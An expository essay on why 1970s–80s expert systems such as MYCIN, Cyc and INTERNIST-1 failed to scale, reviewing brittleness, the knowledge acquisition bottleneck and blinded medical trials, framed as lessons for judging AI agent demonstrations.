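# Why expert system demonstrations failed to scale, and what that means for evaluating AI agents

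## What expert systems and AI agents are, and what a demonstration can show

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written rules from human specialists to cases in one narrow field, such as blood infections or computer configuration. University researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and a small industry grew up to sell them in the 1980s. Several matched specialists in tests, but most of the early commercial ones went out of use within a few years.

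An AI agent, a newer kind of program, is a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Companies introduce agents much as they once introduced expert systems, by showing them succeed at tasks the companies chose. We know how the first expert systems turned out, so their history is evidence of how much a buyer or evaluator can infer from such a demonstration.

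### Rules and the engine that applies them

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the field, defined an expert system as a program that uses knowledge and inference procedures to solve problems hard enough to require significant human expertise (quoted in an early overview by the US National Bureau of Standards, 1982). In his account, the knowledge consists of facts and heuristics, or rules of thumb.

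An expert system stores the rules and facts of its field in a knowledge base, and separate software, called the inference engine, reasons with them. In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) treats this separation as a key aspect of the design. It lets someone correct a rule without changing the engine, and it lets a company sell the engine without rules so that customers can add their own.

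Most rules have an if-then form, and the engine links them into chains. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of a medical program from Stanford, gives the basic pattern: if A, then B; if B, then C; A is true, so C is true. This is forward chaining, which works from the data to the conclusion. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back to the facts that would settle it.

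An invented example shows the steps. A boiler manufacturer wants a program to help its telephone staff decide when to send out a free repair. The knowledge base holds two rules:

- Rule 1: If the water pressure is low and the floor under the boiler is wet, then the boiler is leaking.
- Rule 2: If the boiler is leaking and the boiler is under guarantee, then send a free repair.

A customer calls, and a member of staff uses the program to decide whether to offer a free repair. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2, which has two conditions. The first is "the boiler is leaking", so the engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 1. No rule concludes that the pressure is low or that the floor is wet, so the program displays both as questions, and the member of staff types "yes" to each. Rule 1 now applies, and the engine records a leak. It returns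 to Rule 2, displays a question about the guarantee, receives another "yes" and recommends the repair. Anyone who doubts the recommendation can print the two rules and three answers that led to it.

Now suppose the next customer has the same leak and a three-year-old receipt, but does not know whether the guarantee is still valid. A clerk who knows that the firm's guarantees last five years would know at once that it is. But the knowledge base has no rule for using the purchase date to determine whether a guarantee is still valid, so the member of staff can only enter "unknown". Rule 2 does not apply, and the program stops without a recommendation.

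A missing rule can also cause a worse failure. Suppose the firm adds Rule 3, which tells the customer to top up the water if the pressure is low and the program has found no leak. A third customer has a pipe leaking inside a wall, but the floor is dry. Rule 1 fails, no other rule can establish a leak, and the program tells the customer to add water to a leaking system. Nothing on the screen distinguishes this advice from the good advice the first customer got.

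Expert systems failed in two ways on problems outside their rules. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that fail or answer "I don't know". An engineer who competed with rule-based products for diagnosing network faults recalled, in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, that the products gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their knowledge base. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called systems brittle if they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and did not detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

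Adding a rule about purchase dates takes a minute once somebody has noticed that it is missing. Noticing such gaps was the job of the knowledge engineer. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, the engineer interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, loaded them into an inference engine and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to equal a highly competent professional, but each rule had to go through this cycle. Getting specialists' knowledge into a system was slow and expensive, which limited how far the system could grow, and researchers came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

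### From DENDRAL to the decline

The first expert system was DENDRAL, which a Stanford team developed during the 1960s and 1970s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits the idea and leadership to the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, who worked with Feigenbaum, the chemist Carl Djerassi and Bruce Buchanan. DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. MYCIN, which followed in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and advised on antibiotics, and it did well against human specialists in trials. Its developers then removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning part as EMYCIN, a "shell" that could take rules from any field.

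The shell turned a research method into a product. Teknowledge, one of several start-ups backed by Stanford professors, commercialised EMYCIN, and rivals such as IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group sold their own tools. The industry's favourite proof of value was XCON, a program that configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker. Governments also funded the field. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation computing project, Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, and in 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA began a large programme that relied partly on expert systems. Senator cites estimates that investment reached about a billion dollars a year by 1985.

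Some insiders were uneasy early on. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the start-ups failed, the large companies lost interest and research money disappeared. He called this unlikely and said some people called it the "AI winter".

Much of the AI winter did happen, though less abruptly than the name suggests. Several tool vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the special machines that ran much of the software. Yet Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, found the market in its best shape for three years. It counted several hundred working systems of medium to large size and several thousand smaller ones. American tool vendors' income rose from $88 million to about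 $105 million in 1989, by its estimate, and it forecast $131 million for 1990. It declared that "the AI winter is over" and expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. But almost three decades later, at a meeting of the industry's pioneers transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, said that the idea of every company running several expert systems had not worked out and that the business model had been wrong to begin with.

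How far the market fell short of the forecast depends on what is counted. Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), a follow-up of the first commercial systems, reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out smaller "by an order of magnitude", which would make it about $400 million. The newsletter's $105 million is far lower, but it covers only American tool vendors and their consulting. A US government study, the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, estimated the 1993 world market for AI systems of every kind at about $900 million. North America accounted for some $600 million of this, and AI vendors collected only a third of that North American figure in sales and licence fees. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least four, and by nearly forty on the narrowest count, with ten a fair middle figure.

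### How an AI agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software, instructions and tools around the model. The harness sends the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a way to run code. The model returns text. If the text is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. According to King, an agent can use many turns of this loop to split a goal into subtasks, inspect intermediate results, find errors and change its plan. Many harnesses also include a memory, which makes notes from one session available in another.

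An agent given the boiler customer's email and a photograph of the receipt could read the date, open the firm's guarantee terms, compare the two and recommend the repair, without anyone having written a rule about receipts. The main difference between the two technologies is that an agent's general knowledge comes from training on data, whereas people wrote an expert system's knowledge by hand, one rule at a time. The bottleneck that held back the boiler program therefore does not apply to what an agent learns in training.

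A model's knowledge is harder to correct than an expert system's. An engineer can open a knowledge base, find the faulty rule and change it. A model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, and Bădică and colleagues point out that no one can simply tell it a new fact and have the change last. A developer can put the fact in the instructions, where it works for that session, retrain the model at considerable expense, or have the agent search for the fact in a store of documents. In each case somebody has to supply the fact. If the boiler firm shortened its guarantee last month, a general-purpose model will not contain the change, and a person must write it down where the agent can find it. Most working agents therefore still have some hand-written knowledge in the harness.

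### Demonstration, benchmark, trial and deployment

A demonstration shows a system performing tasks that its makers chose or prepared for. The most famous one in early AI was a conversation between Terry Winograd and SHRDLU, a program from around 1971 that moved simulated blocks around a table and answered questions about them in English. Winograd later said that the conversation had followed a careful script and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even within its world of blocks. The program did produce the answers in the dialogue, but readers were wrong to suppose that it would have handled other questions equally well.

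The expert system company Teknowledge used a wine adviser with about 40 rules as its standard demonstration, according to Software Memories, whose writer had helped the company raise money. When the writer suggested a more serious demonstration, the company said it lacked the resources. In hindsight, the writer considered that answer a better guide to the technology than the wine adviser, because it showed how much work a serious system would need.

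Denny Brown, formerly of Teknowledge, described a more impressive case to the Computer History Museum. His example was a program for detecting fraud among car dealers who borrowed from General Motors' finance arm. Shortly before the test version was ready, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. The team ran the program on that dealer's earlier accounts, and it detected the problem months before the bankruptcy. This is better evidence than a wine list, since the case was real and the loss was large. But the team already knew that this dealer had failed, and a single success doesn't show how often the program would flag healthy dealers or miss others that failed.

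A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Unlike a demonstration, it gives a success rate that can be compared between systems. Its weak points are the choice of tasks and the scoring. A controlled trial compares the system with an alternative, usually people working without it, while keeping other differences small. In stricter trials, the judges do not know which answers came from the machine. Deployment is regular use by people who depend on the result.

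AI researchers in the 1980s knew that a working demonstration was different from a deployed system. Senator observes that many application papers at their main American conference described programs that were not at the scale needed for deployment. In 1989 the field set up a separate conference that accepted only deployed systems. Reid Smith, in *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems*, drew on a program for interpreting measurements from oil wells to argue that moving from prototype to product requires different kinds of people at different stages. *Expert system development methodology and the transition from prototyping to operations*, a case study of a fault-finding program for a satellite relay network, identifies gaining the confidence of end users as a major barrier.

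Deployment also reveals a system's reliability and upkeep, which a short demonstration shows little about. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds when someone repeats the same or a similar task. Upkeep is the continuing work of correcting, extending and updating the system after delivery.

### Four meanings of "scale"

People who say that expert systems "failed to scale" may mean any of four things, and the evidence differs for each.

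**More cases** means that the system does the same narrow job in greater volume and variety. Companies often bought expert systems for this reason. The car lender, for example, had two people who could spot a failing dealer from its books, and they could not keep up. But some systems could not handle the volume either. The engineer commenting on *AI memories* recalled that the best rule-based products for network faults could process only a couple of updates a second, which was far too slow for a real network.

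**A wider field** means that the system takes on neighbouring kinds of problem. The boldest attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that the groundwork would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now holds some 30 million rules, but according to Communications of the ACM, the grand vision did not materialise. Agents start with an advantage here because their underlying models already cover many subjects.

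**A longer life** means that the system stays correct as the world changes. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that if one company gave its knowledge base to another, it would go out of date within a year or two.

**More users** means that people other than the builders get good results. Lenat, who advised Inference Corporation, recalled that customers usually began by switching off the advanced features of its main tool because they did not understand them. Sales figures are a poor measure of this kind of scaling. VP-Expert, a cheap tool for personal computers, had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, but many went to schools, and owning the tool did not mean having a working expert system.

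A system can pass on one of these and fail on another. XCON handled real orders for years but needed heavy upkeep. TurboTax, which one of the pioneers described as an expert system for consumers, has a vast number of users but covers a very narrow field, and its maker has to revise it whenever tax law changes.

About a third of the early commercial systems in Gill's survey were also still thriving in 1992. At the 2018 meeting, Smith listed later applications that ran railways in Hong Kong, scheduled work in the port of Singapore and helped American Express authorise charges. Banks and government offices still use rule engines inside other software to enforce their own procedures. Harmon thought these procedures were much easier to capture than a specialist's judgment, because the organisation had already written them in a rulebook.

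## Arguments from design: brittleness and the difficulty of acquiring knowledge

While the expert system industry was still growing, several researchers explained why a specialist's judgment was so hard to put into rules. They argued from the design of the programs. Anyone who knows which facts a program contains, and in what form, can predict some of its errors without running a trial.

### What MYCIN had no information about

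The best-known argument of this kind, from *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), begins with MYCIN's ontology, meaning the set of things the program could hold information about. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were barely represented. MYCIN asked for many facts about the current patient but had no way to compare one patient with another, so it would have been hard to make it learn from its past cases.

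McCarthy then observed that MYCIN's rules led from findings about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects, but the program contained only their conclusions. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN could not answer a question such as "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" Nor could it estimate when a patient would be ready to go home.

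A program that makes no predictions about the patient cannot detect that its advice will come too late. In McCarthy's example, a doctor enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera patients die from loss of fluid, and the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up.

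A rule about replacing fluids would fix this one case. McCarthy thought the general problem was much harder, because the antibiotic and the fluid loss act at the same time. Every AI system he knew of represented an event by describing the situation that followed it, and this method did not work when two processes ran at once. He called finding a convenient way to express knowledge about such processes a major unsolved problem.

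MYCIN failed more openly on bacteria missing from its list. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the Stanford team had finished the program, and MYCIN answered the name of any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". The user at least learned that the program could not help. The cholera advice, like the instruction to top up a leaking boiler, looked the same as good advice. A vendor could add new bacteria in regular updates, but could fix the cholera advice only after somebody had noticed the fault.

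McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for a way to treat it. In the discussion printed at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, an audience member suggested that a patient would be safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient had common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that whether MYCIN also needed it was "not clear". He said that chess programs worked without common sense, but that many other programs would be useless without it.

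According to his reply, the danger depends on the user as well as the program. An expert in infectious diseases would catch the cholera mistake at once, but needs MYCIN least. A doctor who needs the advice is more likely to miss a subtler mistake of the same kind.

### Why specialists could not simply write down what they knew

Fixing failures caused by missing knowledge meant adding more knowledge, and the theory behind the knowledge acquisition bottleneck explains why this was slow. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He and two colleagues had already observed that human expertise transfers poorly between fields. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. A company moving a shell to a new field therefore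 had to write the rules from scratch.

Textbooks did not contain most of what the engineers needed. According to Feigenbaum, much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert, who "knows more than he is aware of knowing", cannot state it. He thought the knowledge engineer had to draw it out through many specific problems. This yields knowledge one case at a time, and nobody can say beforehand how many cases will be enough.

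Feigenbaum's leading example was a quick success, however. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests at a San Francisco hospital, ran on MYCIN's engine. The team drew 55 new rules from 100 cases, in less than 50 hours with a specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the team required. But PUFF's task was unusually well defined, because an instrument supplied most of its data in a standard form and the program only had to interpret the readings. Acquiring knowledge could take little work in a field with such clear limits.

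Acquiring the knowledge took more work at Xerox, where a team built a program called Pride to help engineers design the paper path inside copiers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that the knowledge was spread over many engineers. Some could produce plausible designs but could not analyse whether they would work. Before writing any code, the team compiled a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The experts corrected it, and the knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly. This exposed knowledge the experts had been using but had not stated.

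Bobrow and his co-authors advised other teams to watch experts solve problems instead of relying on the experts' own descriptions, and to consult several experts early. The developers of the Dipmeter Advisor, a program for interpreting measurements from oil wells, found late in the project that their original expert worked very differently from many of his colleagues. A program can therefore match its own expert's answers perfectly and still give advice that other specialists would dispute.

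### Rules without their reasons

Even when a specialist could state a rule, the program usually didn't contain the reason for it. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, discovered this when he built GUIDON, a program intended to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN stored the age limit and the ban, but none of the steps between them.

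A doctor who knows the reason can decide that stained teeth are an acceptable harm if a child is in danger and no other drug will work. MYCIN could not make that comparison. Its knowledge base also lacked much simpler facts, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule applied to alcoholics over 17 because people assume that children are not alcoholics, but the program had no record of why the age condition was there. When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order in which the developers had entered them. A student who asked why it considered one disease before another could get no better explanation than the rule numbers.

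McCarthy thought the rule format itself was partly to blame. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they have heard. An if-then rule ties the fact to one of these uses, so a programmer has to write more rules for the others.

When the MYCIN team asked the physicians for the reasons behind rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not give them, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Clancey explained that the intermediate steps stay the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them. He also doubted that a diagnostic program should always reason through the causes, because a doctor usually cannot confirm every step, such as the route a bacterium took through the body,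 and often infers such steps from the diagnosis.

Short rules without reasons therefore suited ordinary cases well. An evaluator who tested MYCIN only on those would have seen little sign that anything was missing, because the reasons matter most when a case is unusual enough to justify breaking a rule.

A decade later Clancey went further and questioned whether the bottleneck was mainly in extracting knowledge. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he criticised the view, which he had once shared, that experts have finished knowledge in their heads and engineers transfer it to a machine. He now believed that the MYCIN team had been creating new concepts and models of disease, and so had been doing medical science. The Pride document fits this account, since it combined knowledge the team had found scattered among many engineers. If Clancey was right, better interviews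 could speed up the work only so far, because part of it was inventing a description that nobody yet had.

Bobrow and colleagues described three roads that developers could take, depending on how much of a subject they chose to represent. On the low road, programmers write the knowledge directly into the code, as they did for DENDRAL. This makes the program fast and suits small bodies of knowledge that seldom change. The high road requires fairly complete knowledge of a subject, including its principles, in a form that the program can use for several purposes. SOPHIE, for example, could work out from first principles how an electronic device should behave and then suggest which part had broken. But such programs were usually too slow for large real problems, and only researchers used them.

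MYCIN and most commercial expert systems took the middle road, using explicit rules for one task and ready-made tactics. Bobrow and colleagues recommended this approach for most applications but warned that the rules often did not specify the limits of their validity. They told developers to avoid tasks that depended on common sense, which they called a "tar pit", and tasks that required understanding English or people's intentions. Brittleness was therefore a known drawback of building a system that worked at a useful speed.

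### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) claimed that one large store of everyday knowledge would overcome both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. People fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise runs out, and they learn new things by comparing them with what they already know. Expert systems had too little general knowledge to do either.

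The argument about brittleness rests on an example rule that a medical specialist might enter: if a doctor asks whether a patient has some condition and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule seems sensible because people know what doctors, patients and questions are. In an ordinary expert system, "asked in interview" only names an operation that returns yes, no or unknown, and the program would run identically if code numbers replaced all the words. The rule fails when a patient lies. The specialist could add a list of subjects that people lie about, but would probably forget some, and would need to revise the list as attitudes changed.

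With Cyc, the specialist would instead link "asked in interview" to the general concept of asking a question. Cyc already classed this as a form of communication, and its entry for communication listed the conditions for success: the listener must be able to understand the message, and the speaker must want to convey it. The entry for remembering required the memory to be accurate. Cyc would negate each of these conditions to produce a list of exceptions to the medical rule, so nobody would have to think of them while writing it. The exceptions would include the patient misunderstanding the question, not wanting to give the true answer, or misremembering.

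The same store was supposed to make new knowledge easier to add. To describe Britannia metal, for instance, a worker could copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed. A larger store would be more likely to contain a close match.

The interview example is itself a demonstration, since Lenat and his co-authors chose the rule and showed the few Cyc entries it needed. It also solves only part of the problem, because a doctor who knows that patients sometimes lie still needs to know whether this one is lying. Cyc's designers conceded that it could keep generating less and less likely exceptions.

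Cyc's designers planned a project of roughly a decade. They would first encode by hand about 400 very different articles from a desk encyclopaedia, together with the unstated facts readers need to understand them. Between 10 and 50 workers would then work through the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing, which at a paragraph a day came to about 150 person-years. Unusually, the designers also named two signs of trouble. If they had to keep extending the language in which they wrote the facts, it might need a fundamental redesign. If the demand for new common-sense entries did not fall to about one for every ten articles, the knowledge base might continue to "explode in size". To test whether Cyc cured brittleness, they would connect expert systems to it and measure the improvement.

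Ten years later the project had used about 100 person-years. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported around 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat. That is about five statements per working hour. The language had indeed needed a fundamental change. The original format attached a list of properties to each concept, which made it awkward to express even a simple fact like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so the team moved to a form of mathematical logic. It also stopped attaching numerical certainties to statements, because the numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up.

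Working prototypes included one that filled in tables by finding the answers in several databases and another that searched personnel records for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born. Most of the applications Lenat discussed had not been started. He still had high hopes that software for reading and learning would take over much of the work during the following decade.

By mid-2004 Cyc's knowledge base had grown to 2.2 million facts and rules. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues), a paper from the company that develops Cyc, concluded that comprehensive common sense would take substantially more. People with little training could enter 96 simple facts about terrorist attacks an hour, although many of the entries were wrong. Human experts produced only about three rules an hour. The Cyc team blamed a mismatch between what formal reasoning requires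 and how people think about their own reasoning. Feigenbaum had written something close to this in 1977.

Cyc's existing knowledge made it somewhat easier to add more. In an early trial, software proposed rules based on facts already in the store, and a reviewer could check about 20 an hour. Of these, 7.5 per cent were correct and another 35 per cent needed only minor editing. Reviewing yielded eight or nine usable rules an hour, nearly three times as many as writing them from scratch. This supports the 1985 claim that having knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but the gain was modest and a person still had to check every rule.

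Cyc never became the foundation its designers wanted other programs to share. Its history is strong evidence that people could not write down enough common sense in a decade with the planned staff. It is much weaker evidence about whether common sense would cure brittleness, because the 1995 prototypes were not expert systems facing unfamiliar cases. It also cannot settle whether knowledge learned from text has the same weaknesses, because Cyc was built on hand-written statements.

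### From a design flaw to a failure rate

McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors to run on their own microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some would have accepted this if the vendor kept the medical knowledge up to date. Others said the program was not close to usable outside experiments, because it did not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy supposed that the dispute was partly about whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation, and nobody could settle that by reading MYCIN's rules.

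Inspecting a system's design does show where to expect failures. From MYCIN's ontology alone, one could predict bad advice when the timing of a treatment matters or the patient needs something besides an antibiotic. But the number of failures depends on how often such patients arrive, and the harm depends on whether a doctor notices in time. MYCIN matched specialists in tests despite the gaps in its rules. PUFF's 55 rules covered even less of medicine, yet it agreed with its specialist in about nine in ten cases or more.

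In 1993, Clancey described an exercise he wished he had tried with medical students. He would have shown them cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and to explain each failure. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether the weaknesses visible in a design produce real mistakes. But the students would pick the cases most likely to defeat the program, so measuring how often it failed would still require patients chosen without regard to its weaknesses.

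## Controlled trials of medical expert systems

The MYCIN team did test the program on patients chosen without regard to its weaknesses. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions with those of doctors for ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN and the doctors had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who knew neither MYCIN's methods nor its rules on meningitis picked the patients from a county hospital's records. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

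### The blinded trial of 1979

The team gave the same written summary of each case to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The eight people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital's doctors had given counted as a ninth human prescription.

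Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis acted as judges. For each patient, they wrote down their own choice of drugs, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The team had put the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not tell the judges that one of the prescribers was a program.

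The first two rating categories counted as acceptable. Eight judges rated each prescriber's advice for ten patients, which gave 80 ratings per prescriber. MYCIN's advice was acceptable in 52 of them, or 65 per cent, and no human prescriber scored higher.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by at least five judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
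| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the closest the trial came to an objective measure, since it depends on the cause that doctors eventually found. By that measure MYCIN tied with three of the specialists and with the hospital's own doctors. But the hospital's doctors prescribed unnecessary drugs more often. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one. The measures also rank individuals differently. Specialist 5 covered every treatable infection yet scored only 34, while specialist 1 missed one and scored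 50.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, and ten patients are too few to show that such a lead would hold for other patients. Each patient accounts for eight of the ratings, and one difficult patient can lower all eight, so the 80 ratings are not independent. Counted by patient, MYCIN won the approval of most judges in seven cases out of ten. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Even if the 80 ratings were independent, the interval would run from about 54 to 75 per cent, which includes the scores of six of the nine humans.

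In all three cases that MYCIN lost, it prescribed penicillin alone, and the judges who disagreed mostly wanted two drugs. One of the three was a tie, with four judges choosing penicillin alone and four wanting a second drug with it. If one of those four had switched to penicillin alone, MYCIN would have scored eight out of ten.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but their test compared the whole group, and the medical student's very low score accounts for about half of the variation. The test also used the eight judges' totals as its observations, so it allowed for chance in the choice of judges but not in the choice of patients. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on hard cases of meningitis, but not that it prescribed better.

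### Blinding, judges and disagreement

Two earlier tests, both on blood infections, had taught the team to design the trial this way. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the team's own book, five Stanford faculty members and fellows reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases in the first test. In the second, five Stanford specialists and five from elsewhere reviewed its advice on 15 patients. Both times the judges knew that the advice came from a computer, and a majority of them approved it in about 75 per cent of cases. Some of their comments were about computers rather than the advice itself, such as one judge's doubt that the machine had an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

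MYCIN's earlier score of 75 per cent disappointed the team, which thought a program should win majority approval in at least 90 per cent of cases before doctors used it. But nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored. In the 1979 trial, MYCIN won majority approval in 70 per cent of cases, while the five faculty specialists averaged 44 per cent. MYCIN therefore looked good more because it was compared with humans than because the judges were blinded. Blinding still mattered, because judges may hold advice to a different standard if they know it comes from a computer. Its effect on the score is unknown because the disease, the patients and the judges also changed between the trials.

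Choosing judges from outside Stanford also removed a possible bias in MYCIN's favor. Prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region, so Stanford judges might have approved MYCIN's advice because they shared the habits of the doctors who supplied its rules.

However, the outsiders often disagreed with each other. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student who reanalysed the ratings, found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. If they had approved prescriptions at random at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about half the time. Thirty-seven of the 800 ratings were plainly inconsistent. In 15, a judge rejected a prescription identical to the judge's own, and in 22, a judge rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. Some judges had apparently taken doses into account, although the team had told them not to.

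Such disagreement pulls every score towards the middle. If the judges had split evenly on everything, every prescriber would have scored about 40 out of 80, however good or bad their prescriptions were. MYCIN's 65 per cent therefore does not mean that 35 per cent of its advice was wrong. Letsinger also scored the judges against one another, using only the cases where a judge's own choice matched a prescription on the list. The judges averaged 70 per cent, and half of them outscored MYCIN, although they may have benefited from seeing the ten prescriptions before choosing their own.

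These details are easily misreported. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a set of lecture slides, gives MYCIN 65 points out of 80, which would be 81 per cent, but 65 was its percentage score.

### INTERNIST-1 and the cases it could not have solved

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine, but a team at the University of Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and held more than 500 diseases. For each disease, it listed the possible findings, with hand-set numbers for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had that finding. The program added up points for and against each disease and chose one when its score was far enough ahead of the scores of competing diseases.

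*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on hospital cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 1969. In each case, an expert discusses a difficult patient and commits to a diagnosis before seeing the pathologist's results. Those results gave the trial a firmer standard than judges' opinions would have. The team compared the program with the doctors who had treated the patients and with the expert discussants, who had worked from the same published findings as the program.

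| Major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 major diagnoses (58 per cent), the treating doctors found 28 (65 per cent), and the expert discussants found 35 (81 per cent).

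However, the choice of cases favored the program. Miller and colleagues rejected 23 of the 42 cases they considered because at least one major diagnosis in each was missing from the knowledge base. They argued that these cases would be an unfair test, since the program could not name a disease it did not contain. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults in the scoring method. But a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot check whether the right disease is in the knowledge base without already knowing the diagnosis.

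The gap was large even though the knowledge base held an estimated 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three major diagnoses and each has a 75 per cent chance of being included, the chance that all three are included is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent.

The program's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to a brain disorder that follows liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

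### Four commercial programs on 105 cases

By the 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable. Each program then produced its own ranked list.

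Each program listed the correct diagnosis in between 52 and 71 per cent of cases. On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 per cent of a program's suggestions relevant, and no program suggested even half of the diagnoses on the experts' own list. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

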